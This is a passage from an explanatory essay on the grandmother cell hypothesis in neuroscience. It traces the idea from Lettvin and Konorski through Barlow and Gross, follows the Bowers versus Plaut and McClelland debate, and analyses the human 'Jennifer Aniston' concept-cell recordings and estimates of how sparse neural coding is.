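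Gross's article dates the story to 1967 in its abstract and to about 1969 in its text. The later date is more likely, because Roth's novel came out in 1969 and the abstract places a similar proposal by Jerzy Konorski, published in 1967, a few years before the story. The surviving wording comes from a letter Lettvin sent to Horace Barlow in 1995, so details such as the number 18,000 may differ from what the students heard.

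### Pontifical, gnostic and cardinal cells

Writers often mention the grandmother cell together with three other hypothetical cells. The oldest is the "pontifical" cell that William James described in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), a single central cell to which a person's consciousness is attached. All the other cells act on it, and its successive states correspond to the person's successive thoughts. Such a cell would be the opposite of selective, because it would take part in every percept. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 and described the brain as "a million-fold democracy" of cells.

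In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), Konorski proposed "gnostic" units, from the Greek word for knowledge. He argued that people perceive faces, animals and objects, not the lines and corners that activated the cells physiologists had studied. He therefore extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to units that each represent a whole perception, with more than one unit for each perception. He grouped the units into "gnostic fields", areas of cortex for categories such as faces, places and emotional expressions. He predicted that damage to a field would cause a matching agnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise one kind of thing.

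Konorski could build on evidence from brain damage. Some people can no longer recognise faces after damage to the underside of the temporal lobe, and monkeys with damage to the inferotemporal cortex have trouble distinguishing what they see. Gross finds Konorski's map of the fields remarkably similar to later views of the visual cortex. But these findings support the fields more than the units, because damage to a face area would impair face recognition just as badly if each face corresponded to a pattern across all the area's cells.

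Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) set out a "neuron doctrine" in five statements that he called dogmas and admitted were speculative. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth restates his earlier interpretation of a cell's firing rate as a measure of certainty.

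Gross reports that Barlow thought a single cell could not represent a percept because percepts vary in too many ways. Barlow called the cells in his own theory "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. A cardinal cell contributes to a percept roughly as a word contributes to a sentence. The sight of a grandmother asleep in a red chair might activate cells for an old woman, sleep, redness and a chair, and the cell for redness would also help represent a fire engine.

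| Hypothetical cell | Cells that serve one percept | Percepts that one cell serves |
|---|---|---|
| Pontifical cell (James, 1890) | One, on which all the others act | All of them, in turn |
| Gnostic unit (Konorski, 1967) | Several, with the same response | One |
| Grandmother cell (Lettvin, about 1969) | Some 18,000 in the story, with the same response | One |
| Cardinal cell (Barlow, 1972) | A small number, with different responses | Many |

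Gnostic units and grandmother cells both form a local code with spare copies, while the cardinal cells that Barlow proposed in 1972 form a sparse code. Cardinal cells are therefore not grandmother cells, although Barlow's doctrine gives single cells a great deal of meaning.

David Marr, who studied vision as a problem of computation, had a more basic objection to the doctrine. Barlow's first dogma is that describing how single cells respond to and influence one another is enough to explain what the nervous system does. In a passage from *Vision* (1982), quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but thought Barlow had left out the computational theory, an account of the problem the system solves. If Marr is right, a physiologist who found a grandmother cell would still have to explain how the brain recognises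 grandmothers.

### Hand and face cells in monkeys

From 1969 Gross and his colleagues at MIT reported cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Gross had reviewed Konorski's book for *Science* the year before, and his colleagues were already talking about grandmother cells. He thinks these ideas probably primed the group to make the discovery. They may have influenced which objects the experimenters tried, but they do not explain the responses, which several other laboratories began to confirm about ten years later. According to Zimmer (2009) in *Discover* magazine, Gross resisted the names "hand cell" and "face cell". Konorski nevertheless saw the results as confirmation of his gnostic units.

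Gross argued that most face cells are not grandmother cells. Under a strict definition, a grandmother cell for a face must respond only to that face, whatever its size, orientation or colour. Even the most selective face cells usually respond to several other faces, though more weakly. They also differ in which aspects of a face affect them. Gross concluded that the cells probably work as an ensemble, so that a grandmother's face is represented by a pattern of activity across many cells that also respond to other faces.

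Researchers had found little good evidence of cells specialised for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit and tree branches. Gross suggested that faces are special because monkeys need to tell them apart more than they need to tell bananas apart, and because faces resemble one another more closely. A monkey that had to distinguish individual bananas would probably develop an ensemble of banana cells too. Training can make inferotemporal cells highly specific to arbitrary objects, and Gross thought these cells did seem to meet the requirements for a grandmother cell. He said much the same of some cells in the human hippocampus, the region where others later found the "Jennifer Aniston" cell.

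One of the most selective face cells on record comes from a 1992 study by Young and Yamane. Among 850 cells in the monkey's temporal lobe, they found one that responded strongly to one of 27 faces, weakly to another, and not to the rest. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), David Plaut and James McClelland, who build network models with distributed codes, point out that the cell may have responded to some detail that only this one of the 27 faces had, and that the experimenters would have had to vary the face systematically to find out. They add that a supporter of grandmother cells can say the other 849 cells stand for faces the experimenters did not show, but the selective cell might have responded to some of those faces too.

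Suppose a cell responds to one face in fifty, and experimenters show the monkey 27 faces chosen at random. The probability that the cell responds to exactly one of them is 27 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁶, or about 32 per cent. If the monkey could tell a thousand faces apart, the cell would respond to about twenty of them. A response to just one of 27 faces is therefore weak evidence that a cell responds to only one face.

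### Too many things, too few cells

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, is the best-known recent defender of grandmother cells. He made his case in 2009 in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, to which Plaut and McClelland were replying. In a later post, Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, complained that critics were still attacking a version nobody held. The objection he had most in mind runs as follows:

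1. If the brain uses grandmother cells, everything that a person could recognise needs a cell of its own.
2. There are more such things than there are cells to represent them.
3. The brain therefore does not use grandmother cells.

Doris Tsao made this argument in an interview about *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a 2017 monkey study she published with Le Chang. There are six billion people on Earth, she said, and nobody has six billion cells for faces. Bowers accepts that there are too few cells for every possible face, scene and sentence. He rejects the first premise, because the theory is about how people identify familiar things, and nobody has to identify six billion people.

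Restricting the theory in this way removes most of the difficulty. If a person knows 100,000 people, objects and words, and each has 18,000 cells as in Lettvin's story, the total is 1.8 billion cells, which is large but possible in a brain with tens of billions of neurons. The scheme is still inefficient, because a hundred grandmother cells can represent at most a hundred things, while a hundred cells firing in different combinations of five can produce about 75 million patterns.

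Critics have extended the objection to different views of the same thing. People can see that their grandmother has turned her head or put on a hat, and there cannot be a separate cell for every combination of angle, clothes and lighting. The usual reply is that a grandmother cell is invariant, so it fires for all these views, while cells at earlier stages register the angle and the hat. Bowers replies in this way when he suggests that the vividness of a particular tulip may come from the set of cells active across all levels of the visual system. The reply works, but it means that grandmother cells would only identify the person, and a distributed pattern would carry everything else in the scene.

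Chang and Tsao showed monkeys pictures of unfamiliar human faces and found no cells in the inferotemporal cortex that responded to only one of them. Each cell's response varied along a single dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and the combined activity of about 200 cells identified a face. Chang and Tsao concluded that single face cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers considers this the wrong test, because no theory predicts that a monkey has cells for people it does not know. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection to other studies.

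The recordings show that a distributed code is enough to tell new faces apart. The same code could also distinguish familiar faces, so there is less need for dedicated cells. But Bowers is right that the experiment cannot rule out additional cells for faces the monkey knows well.

### The death of a cell

Nerve cells die, yet people do not suddenly forget one relative and nobody else. This counts against a code with one cell per thing, but a few cells per thing would be enough to avoid the problem. If a tenth of a person's cells died at random, a person with one cell for each familiar thing would lose about a tenth of those things. With six cells for each, the loss would be about one thing in a million. In Lettvin's scheme, about 16,200 of the 18,000 cells that represent the grandmother would survive.

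But the copies also make it hard to tell such a code apart from a distributed one. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with the interactive activation model, a 1981 network by McClelland and David Rumelhart that recognises four-letter words. The model has one unit for each word, which receives connections from units for letters in particular positions. When the input is "blur", the unit for "blur" becomes strongly active, but the unit for "blue" also becomes partly active because the first three letters match. If each word had many copies of its unit, many units would be active for every word and every unit would be at least partly active for several words, as an experimenter would also see in a distributed code.

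The model also shows that a code is local or distributed only in relation to the things being represented. Its letter units form a local code for letters, since each stands for one letter in one position, but a distributed code for words, since "time" activates four of them and each also helps to represent other words. A physiologist who finds a cell for noses has therefore found a local code for noses and possibly part of a distributed code for faces.

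Bowers tries to avoid the difficulty by distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it "codes for". A cell could respond to several people and still code for one of them. Plaut and McClelland object that he does not define "codes for". They suggest he must mean where the system stores its knowledge, which in a network is in the connections between units. If the one unit for "time" is deleted from the 1981 model, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. The unit clearly belongs to the word in this sense, but recordings of activity alone cannot establish that. An experimenter would have to know the cell's connections or, like Lettvin's surgeon, remove the cells and see what was lost.

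### New objects

People recognise a slice of toast as toast even if they have never seen that slice before. Plaut and McClelland consider this a deeper problem for the grandmother cell theory than the number of cells it would need. If recognising a thing required the firing of a cell dedicated to it, and a cell could become dedicated to a thing only through experience with it, nobody could recognise a new slice of toast, or most of the cars and dogs they pass in the street.

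A cell could stand for a class of things, such as toast, but Plaut and McClelland ask which classes should have cells. Toast varies in its bread, slicing and browning, and in whether it has butter or Marmite on it. However finely the theorist divides toast into classes, some slices that share a cell will differ in ways that sometimes matter. The theorist could instead assign a cell to every slice the person has ever eaten and let all those cells contribute to recognising the next slice. The knowledge of toast would then lie in the connections of many cells, and the code would no longer be local.

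Bowers replied in 2010 that a tulip on McClelland's dining table needs its own cell only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and he recognises the tulip when that cell fires above a threshold. This is a reasonable explanation of how a person recognises a new tulip as a tulip. It also implies that the cells a person has depend on what they have learned, so a florist would have more tulip cells than other people.

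Plaut and McClelland's main argument is that a cell cannot owe its role to experience with an object the person has never met, however many cells the brain has. In his later post, Bowers instead describes them as having argued that there are too few neurons to code for all experiences. The reply about tulips in general explains how a person could recognise a new tulip, but it leaves open how they notice and remember what is different about it. If they do so through the pattern of activity at lower levels, Bowers's account needs distributed knowledge as well as tulip cells.

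### Similar objects

In a purely local code, the patterns for any two things share no active cells. In the sparse column of the four-cell example, the cup and the dog shared an active cell, so a system that learned something about the cup could apply it partly to the dog. Plaut and McClelland regard this overlap as a main advantage of distributed codes because it reflects how alike two things are and can be adjusted by learning. They cite recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex by Kiani and colleagues (2007), in which activity across many cells grouped pictures of objects into clusters, as it does in trained networks.

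The argument works against cells that respond to one thing and nothing else. But in Bowers's version, a cell responds most strongly to one familiar thing and less strongly to similar things, and identification happens only when the response passes a threshold. A grandmother's cell might fire fifty times a second for her, twenty for her sister and two for the postman. With the threshold at forty, only the grandmother is identified, but the weaker response still reflects her sister's likeness to her. On this view, the weak responses that led Gross to exclude most face cells no longer disqualify them.

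The threshold shares a problem with the edge filters. If the grandmother's cell fires less when she is far away or in shadow, its rate may fall below forty while she is in view, or match its rate for her well-lit sister. Bowers could answer that such changes barely affect cells at a late stage, or that the brain compares the grandmother's cell with the sister's and picks the more active one. That comparison would make identification depend on more than one cell's output.

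The weak response to the sister's face is also in tension with Bowers's own definition. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes Bowers's 2009 requirement that a unit code for one familiar thing and not "directly contribute to the representation of anything else". If the brain uses the twenty spikes a second to represent the sister's face, the cell contributes to representing someone else. If the brain ignores them, they cannot explain how it handles similarity. Bowers can keep both claims only if the sister has cells of her own and the weak responses merely accompany the firing of those cells.

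Plaut and McClelland's case also has limits. Bowers had presented highly selective cells as a problem for distributed models, which he took to require that many units respond to each thing and that each unit respond to many unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland answered that their approach requires neither. The number of active units a network develops depends on its task, and tasks that require different outputs for similar inputs, such as recognising faces, tend to produce fewer. Their approach can therefore accommodate a very selective cell, but finding one does little to test it. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), who record from human cells, praised Bowers in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* for bringing psychological models and physiology together.

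### From a joke to a textbook example

The term spread from laboratory talk to journals within a few years. Gross notes that Barlow criticised the idea in 1972 without explicitly defining it, and that by 1973 Colin Blakemore was writing of a "great debate" about it. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that there was a cell for one's grandmother but added that they had "no good alternative to offer". Textbooks then presented the grandmother cell as the extreme alternative to codes that use many cells, and rejected it. An absurd version, in which one irreplaceable cell stands for each possible thing, is the easiest to reject.

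Rossion and Taubert, whom Bowers quotes, wrote in 2017 that researchers on face cells had never seriously considered the idea of grandmother cells. That is hard to reconcile with Konorski's book or his reading of Gross's results. But Bowers agrees that supporters are rare, and names himself, Mike Page and Simon Thorpe as three "oddballs" who defend the idea. He adds that artificial networks sometimes learn such units, but that claim needs separate evidence.

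In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) gives a historian and philosopher's account of why the idea lasted. In her view, the joke became a metaphor that joined research on how cells respond selectively, how cells with similar responses lie close together, and how later stages of the brain combine signals from earlier ones. The metaphor entered scientific debate without a fixed meaning. Researchers had not settled whether a grandmother cell responds to sounds and smells as well as sights, or whether it stands for one's own grandmother or for grandmothers in general.

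Barwich calls the grandmother cell idea a failure, although nobody has disproved it. It describes a cell with a very specific response but doesn't explain how the brain produces that response. She thinks this drew attention away from other explanations, especially sparse codes that the brain builds by learning which things go together. As she understands it, a grandmother cell comes at the end of a hierarchy that assembles features into objects, while a sparse code needs no such hierarchy.

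Asim Roy, who believes that the brain contains many grandmother cells, disputes this contrast. In a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, Roy (2020) points out that Gross described the original grandmother cell as multimodal, meaning it would respond through more than one sense. A cell that fires for both a face and a spoken name must have acquired that link by association. Roy concludes that grandmother cells and the concept cells recorded in humans are the same, so that any argument against one applies to the other.

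Roy is right that nothing in Gross's definition excludes associative learning. Barwich contrasts two explanations of how a selective cell arises, and both could produce a cell that meets the definition. But the two kinds of cell can still differ in how many things each responds to, which experiments would have to determine. The four-cell example contradicts Roy's other claim, that a cell whose activity has a meaning cannot be part of a population code. In the example's sparse column, a burst from cell A means "cup or tree", and the brain needs cell B or cell D to know which.

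Roy's definition is wider than Gross's. In 2013 he counted cells for categories such as animals, cars and houses as grandmother cells, and cited as evidence "nest cells" in the mouse hippocampus, which fire when the animal sees a nest, wherever it is. Barwich objects to defenders who rescue the idea by adjusting its definition to fit new observations. A contributor to a 2017 journal issue on grandmother cells argues, in a comment on Bowers's post, that a grandmother is one individual, so a cell for a category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell. Gross's hand cells therefore qualify under Roy's definition but not under this one, although both sides accept the same recordings.

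## Human neurons that respond to one celebrity

Neuroscientists can look for very selective cells in the human brain by recording from epilepsy patients. When drugs do not control a patient's seizures, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue, the surgeons first implant electrodes in several parts of the brain and wait for seizures, which can take a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how laboratories thread microwires 40 micrometres wide through these electrodes. The wires protrude a few millimetres from the tip and pick up spikes from single cells while the patient looks at pictures.

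Many of the electrodes end in the medial (inner) temporal lobe because some forms of epilepsy start there. This region includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortices. It receives signals from the late stages of the visual pathway.

### The 2005 experiment

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings from eight such patients. In earlier work the team had noticed a cell that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and others that responded to the Beatles, *The Simpsons* and Michael Jordan. For the 2005 paper they searched for such cells systematically, in two stages.

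In a screening session, usually early in the morning, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the experimenters had picked after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared on a laptop for one second, six times, in shuffled order. To stay attentive, the patient pressed a key to report whether each picture contained a face. The experimenters quickly analysed the recordings to find the pictures that had drawn a response. In a testing session, if possible within a few hours, they showed three to eight views of the person or thing in each of those pictures. This session had about 89 pictures, covering about 14 people or things, and lasted around half an hour.

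The experimenters counted spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over its six showings. They accepted a response if the median was at least two spikes and was more than five standard deviations above the average count before the pictures appeared. The standard deviation measures how much the count varies when nothing is on the screen, so random variation rarely produces a count that high. These criteria also exclude weak responses, so a cell that meets them for one picture may still respond weakly to others.

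Physiologists use "unit" to mean a group of spikes that the sorting software has separated, which is different from a unit in a neural network. The spikes in a single unit come from one cell, while a multi-unit mixes spikes from several neighbouring cells that the software could not tell apart.

| Recorded units | All | Single units | Multi-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 993 | 343 | 650 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 | 68 |
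| Invariant to a person, landmark, animal or object | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| Invariant to two of these | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Of the 51 invariant units, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

### How the team tested invariance

The team called a unit invariant if it responded mainly, but not necessarily only, to different pictures of one subject. They measured this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a threshold on the spike count separates pictures of one person from all the others. With a very high threshold, no picture passes. As the threshold falls, pictures of the person begin to pass (hits), and eventually other pictures do too (false positives). The curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate.

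The area under the curve is the probability that a random picture of the person draws more spikes than a random other picture, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two pictures of an actress draw 5 and 3 spikes, and four other pictures draw 4, 0, 0 and 0. The actress's picture draws more spikes in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the area is 0.875. A unit that did not distinguish her from anyone else would have an area of about 0.5.

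To rule out luck, the team repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures, each the same size as the set showing the person. A unit passed if its real score was higher than all 99. This test separates a response to a person from a response to one photograph. If a unit responded to only one of seven photographs of an actress, among 87 pictures in all, about eight of the random sets would contain that photograph and score about as high, so the unit would almost certainly fail.

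It is much less sensitive to whether a unit also responds to a second person. A unit that responded equally to seven pictures of one actress and four of another, and to none of the other 76 pictures, would still score 0.975 for the first actress.

### The Aniston, Berry and Sydney Opera House units

The most famous unit was a cell in one patient's left posterior hippocampus. It responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of those seven pictures appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes in the 700 milliseconds before. The area under its ROC curve was 1.00. The cell did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which the team counted among the "other" pictures. Counting them as pictures of Aniston would have lowered the area under the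 curve.

A cell in the right anterior hippocampus of another patient responded to the actress Halle Berry. *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* (Quian Quiroga, 2013) lists what drove it: four ordinary pictures of her, three of her dressed as Catwoman, a caricature and her written name. It did not respond to five caricatures of other people, seven other names or 78 other pictures, nor to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. Her written name shares no visual features with her face, so no simple property of the images can explain the whole pattern.

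The third example responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, but not to the words "Eiffel Tower". The patient mistook the temple for the Sydney Opera House, so the team treated the two buildings as one landmark. The response apparently depended on which building the patient thought it was, although the buildings' similar appearance could also explain it. Quian Quiroga calls this unit a neuron in his popular account, but the 2005 article classifies it as a multi-unit, so the responses to the two buildings and to the words may have come from different cells.

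Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a subject and its written name but to no other name, although the team tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Some neuroscientists later made this property part of the definition of a "concept cell". Under that strict definition, the 2005 study found at most eight concept cells, not 51. Researchers have reported a similar property in units in CLIP.

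### Why the team did not claim one cell per person

Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the medial temporal lobe uses a sparse and "explicit" code, in which a very small number of cells is enough to identify who is in a picture. They gave three reasons for not concluding that a cell stands for one person only:

1. Some units responded to more than one person or object.
2. In half an hour, the team could show only a tiny share of the things that a patient might recognise.
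3. They had found pictures that drove the cells in this short time, which suggests that each cell responds to more than one kind of thing.

The eight units that responded to two subjects are weaker evidence against one-subject neurons than their number suggests, because six were multi-units, which could combine two cells that each respond to one subject. Only two of the 30 invariant single units responded to two subjects. However, Gosline (2005), in *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'*, reported that the Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

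The other two reasons depend on how likely an experimenter is to find a very selective cell. If a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a person can recognise, the probability that it responds to at least one of *n* random pictures is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If an experimenter shows 90 pictures, a cell that responds to one thing in 10,000 has a 0.9 per cent chance of responding to any of them, and a cell that responds to one thing in 200 has a 36 per cent chance. Among a thousand cells, the experimenter would expect about nine to respond in the first case and about 360 in the second. The 2005 team found 132 responsive units among 993, far more than nine.

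Quian Quiroga recalls selecting pictures for each patient, starting with things the patient knew well, because he expected more cells to respond to a patient's mother than to a stranger. In a football fan, he found a cell that responded to the footballer Diego Maradona. With a patient obsessed with the *Rocky* films, he tried one character after another until a cell responded to the actor Mr. T.

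Using familiar pictures can make very selective cells much easier to find. Suppose each cell responds to exactly one of 10,000 things, and half of the cells respond to one of the 500 things the patient knows best. If the experimenter picks all 90 pictures from those 500, the chance that a given cell responds is 0.5 × 90/500, or 9 per cent. A thousand cells would then give about 90 responsive ones, not far from the number the team found. Finding responses quickly is therefore compatible with each cell responding to only one thing.

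In the screening sessions, which the team had not designed around repeated views of a few subjects, responsive units responded to an average of 3.1 per cent of the pictures, or about three of 94. Some of those units combined signals from several cells, but the average is still hard to reconcile with each cell responding to only one subject.

### Estimates of how many things drive one cell

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated *a*, which they called sparseness, from the recordings themselves. They started by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability density of *a* is

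*f*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) × *C*(*S*, *s*) × *a*ˢ × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

where *C*(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. The mean of this distribution is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2). For a cell that responds to one of 100 pictures, the mean is about 2 per cent, and for a cell that responds to none it is still about 1 per cent. However selective a cell is, recording from it alone with 100 pictures cannot give a mean estimate below that.

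Waydo and colleagues therefore combined all the cells in each session, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the 2005 threshold, the mean estimate was 0.54 per cent, and they considered values between 0.2 and 1 per cent most likely. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, 0.54 per cent means that a typical picture activates about five million of them. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

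The researchers thought the true figure was probably lower, because electrodes miss many silent cells and familiar pictures draw more responses than unfamiliar ones. They also considered that the cells might signal how recent or familiar a picture is. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking.

The calculation assumed that every cell has the same sparseness, which fits poorly with the number of units that responded. For a typical session, the model predicted about 16 responsive units and 18 pictures that evoked a response. The averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. About half as many units responded as predicted, and each responded to more pictures, as one would expect if a few cells respond fairly often and most hardly ever do.

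The physicists John Collins and Dezhe Jin made this objection in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*. They pointed out that a system of grandmother cells would also need cells with a distributed code to supply its input. An average over both kinds would hide the very selective ones. They concluded that fewer than 5 per cent of the detected cells belong to the distributed population and that the rest could be grandmother cells.

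Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the idea on newer recordings that used about 100 pictures. A model with a single sparseness for all cells fitted the data extremely poorly. A model with two populations fitted the hippocampus well but other areas less well, especially the parahippocampal cortex. In the hippocampus, 7 per cent of the cells responded to 2.6 per cent of the pictures, and the other 93 per cent responded to about 0.1 per cent of them.

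These figures imply that the cells an experimenter notices are far from typical. If a thousand hippocampal cells were tested with 100 pictures, about 65 of the 70 less selective cells would respond to at least one picture, but only about 89 of the 930 very selective cells would. Nearly all the cells that responded to two or more pictures would come from the less selective group (about 52 cells, compared with about four from the very selective group).

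Even so, 0.1 per cent of 10,000 to 30,000 things is 10 to 30 things per cell. To reach one thing per cell, Collins and Jin allowed for silent cells that the electrodes had missed, perhaps thirty times as many as the reported ones. Spreading the same responses over thirty times as many cells would lower the rate to about one thing in 30,000. Grandmother cells are possible by their calculation, but it depends on cells whose responses nobody has recorded.

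Quian Quiroga and three colleagues took the opposite side in a 2008 article whose title described the code as "sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding". Both sides agree that the most selective cells respond to very few things, but they disagree about whether a cell can respond to only one, which recordings with a hundred pictures cannot settle.

### The "Jennifer Aniston cell" in the press

Press coverage was less cautious. In *New Scientist*, Gosline told people who had watched many reruns of *Friends* that they probably had at least one "Jennifer Aniston cell". By Waydo and colleagues' estimate, a viewer would have millions of cells that respond to her, and each would also respond to other things. Gosline did mention the response to Kudrow and suggested that testing more pictures might have revealed other responses.

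Universities were the first to overstate the finding. Caltech (2005) announced that "a single neuron can recognize people, landmarks, and objects" and called neurons "thinking cells". The scientific article claimed only that a very small number of neurons could in principle reveal who was in the picture. Being able to identify Aniston from a cell's spikes does not show that the cell recognises her, because other cells may have done so first and passed the result on.

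In 2009, National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* introduced an "Oprah Winfrey neuron" and a "Saddam Hussein neuron". Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* also claimed that the cell stores the concept, which recordings of its responses cannot establish. In Barwich's view, popular accounts regularly revived the grandmother cell idea, although the more careful writers noted that Quian Quiroga himself rejected it.

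Even careful accounts differed widely on how many neurons respond to one individual. In 2009 National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* reported that Quian Quiroga suspected there were perhaps hundreds. Discover (2009) reported that his group had calculated about a million, each responding to a few dozen images. The larger number deserves more weight because it comes from a statistical analysis.

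### Memory cells, not the last stage of vision

The cells seem to be what Konorski's hierarchy predicted, but they lie beyond the visual pathway, in a region needed for memory. They start responding about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, consider this too late for visual perception and attribute the responses to memory. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, concluded from differences in the timing and selectivity of the region's cells that it also has its own processing stages.

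Brain damage provides stronger evidence that concept cells are not the last stage of visual recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted in 2005 that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. Surgeons removed much of this region from the patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, but he performed much like other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. If concept cells were the last stage, he should have had trouble recognising people he knew before the operation.

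The cells' responses also depend on the patient's experience. Rey, Ison and colleagues describe a cell in a British patient that responded to Prince William, to Kate Middleton and to the two together, four weeks before their wedding. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a cell that responded to various photographs of Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They attribute this pattern to an association the patient had formed, because a cell for the characters of *Rocky* should have responded to Stallone too. They cite experiments in which cells quickly began to respond to a second subject after the patient learned to connect it with the first.

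This explains why a concept cell may respond to several related things, but it also makes the idea harder to test. Almost any two celebrities have something in common, so an experimenter who looks for a connection only after finding that a cell responds to both will usually find one. Experiments that create a new association and then look for a change in the cell's responses avoid this problem.

### Names, stories and sleep

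*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, published by Quian Quiroga's group in 2009, extended the test of invariance to sound. The group used three pictures of each subject, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer. A cell in the hippocampus responded to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms and, more weakly, to a picture of Whoopi Goldberg. A cell in the entorhinal cortex responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else presented in the session.

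Some researchers have proposed that many cells in the hippocampus and amygdala are "feature neurons", which respond to faces with similar visual features, whoever the faces belong to. This cannot explain a response to a spoken name, but it could still be right about many of the cells that respond to pictures alone. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment behind the proposal showed each picture only once and accepted responses just two standard deviations above the resting rate, so many of them could be due to chance. They add that the responses came about 438 milliseconds after the picture, which they consider too late for visual analysis.

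Collins and Jin had raised another possibility, that a cell that seems to stand for a person may instead stand for a remembered event involving that person. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) provided relevant evidence in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, recording 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In each session, patients learned two stories about each of two people or places. For example, in one story the narrator met the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and the other story had a different setting.

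During learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places, and only one of these units also distinguished the two stories about that person or place. One typical unit fired about 5 times a second at rest and about 25 times a second when the Argentine television host Diego Topa appeared, whichever story he was in. The team could record 22 of the 33 units while patients retold the stories from memory, and 16 of those still distinguished the two people or places, while none distinguished the stories. A computer program that used all the recorded units identified the person or place correctly 84 per cent of the time but the story only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

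These results are evidence against the idea that the 33 units stood for particular events. They are weaker evidence that the hippocampus has no cells for events. None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories during learning. But if only one cell in 10,000 responded to any given story, there would be only about a 25 per cent chance of finding one among 704 units, with four stories per session.

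The same region may also use a distributed code for other information. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that, in 24 patients, the combined activity of many hippocampal cells represented five categories of pictures. This is compatible with concept cells, since a code for categories and a code for individuals can use different cells, or the same cells in different ways.

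Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed such cells through the night in 17 patients. After a morning screening session with 100 to 150 pictures, they built a simple story from up to 12 that had drawn responses. Patients learned the story in the evening and retold it from memory. Of 1,415 recorded units, 339 responded to at least one of the pictures. The team excluded 25 that responded to more than one and called the remaining 314 "selective". They used the term "concept cells" only for the 86 selective units that also responded to the written name of the picture's subject.

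This study defines a concept cell as one that responds to exactly one subject, so the count of 86 is not evidence that such cells respond to only one. Twelve pictures are also too few to show this, as were the 27 faces in Young and Yamane's study of monkeys.

Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before a picture of the subject they respond to reappeared, while the patient was recalling that part of the story and saw nothing related to it. During slow-wave sleep, the cells that respond to the story's subjects became active together again, particularly during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast activity that researchers associate with strengthening memories. The cells did not fire in the order of the story, so the team concluded that the reactivation reflects what the story contained but not the sequence of its events.

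## How feature visualisation makes a unit's preferred image

Physiologists find a cell's best stimulus largely by guessing, as Hubel and Wiesel did with their complex cells. Researchers who study an artificial network can calculate instead of guessing, because they can read all its weights. For each pixel in a picture, a computer can work out whether brightening or darkening it would raise a chosen unit's activation. Feature visualisation starts with a meaningless picture and repeatedly does this calculation and adjusts the pixels until the picture activates the unit strongly. The final picture is the unit's preferred image.

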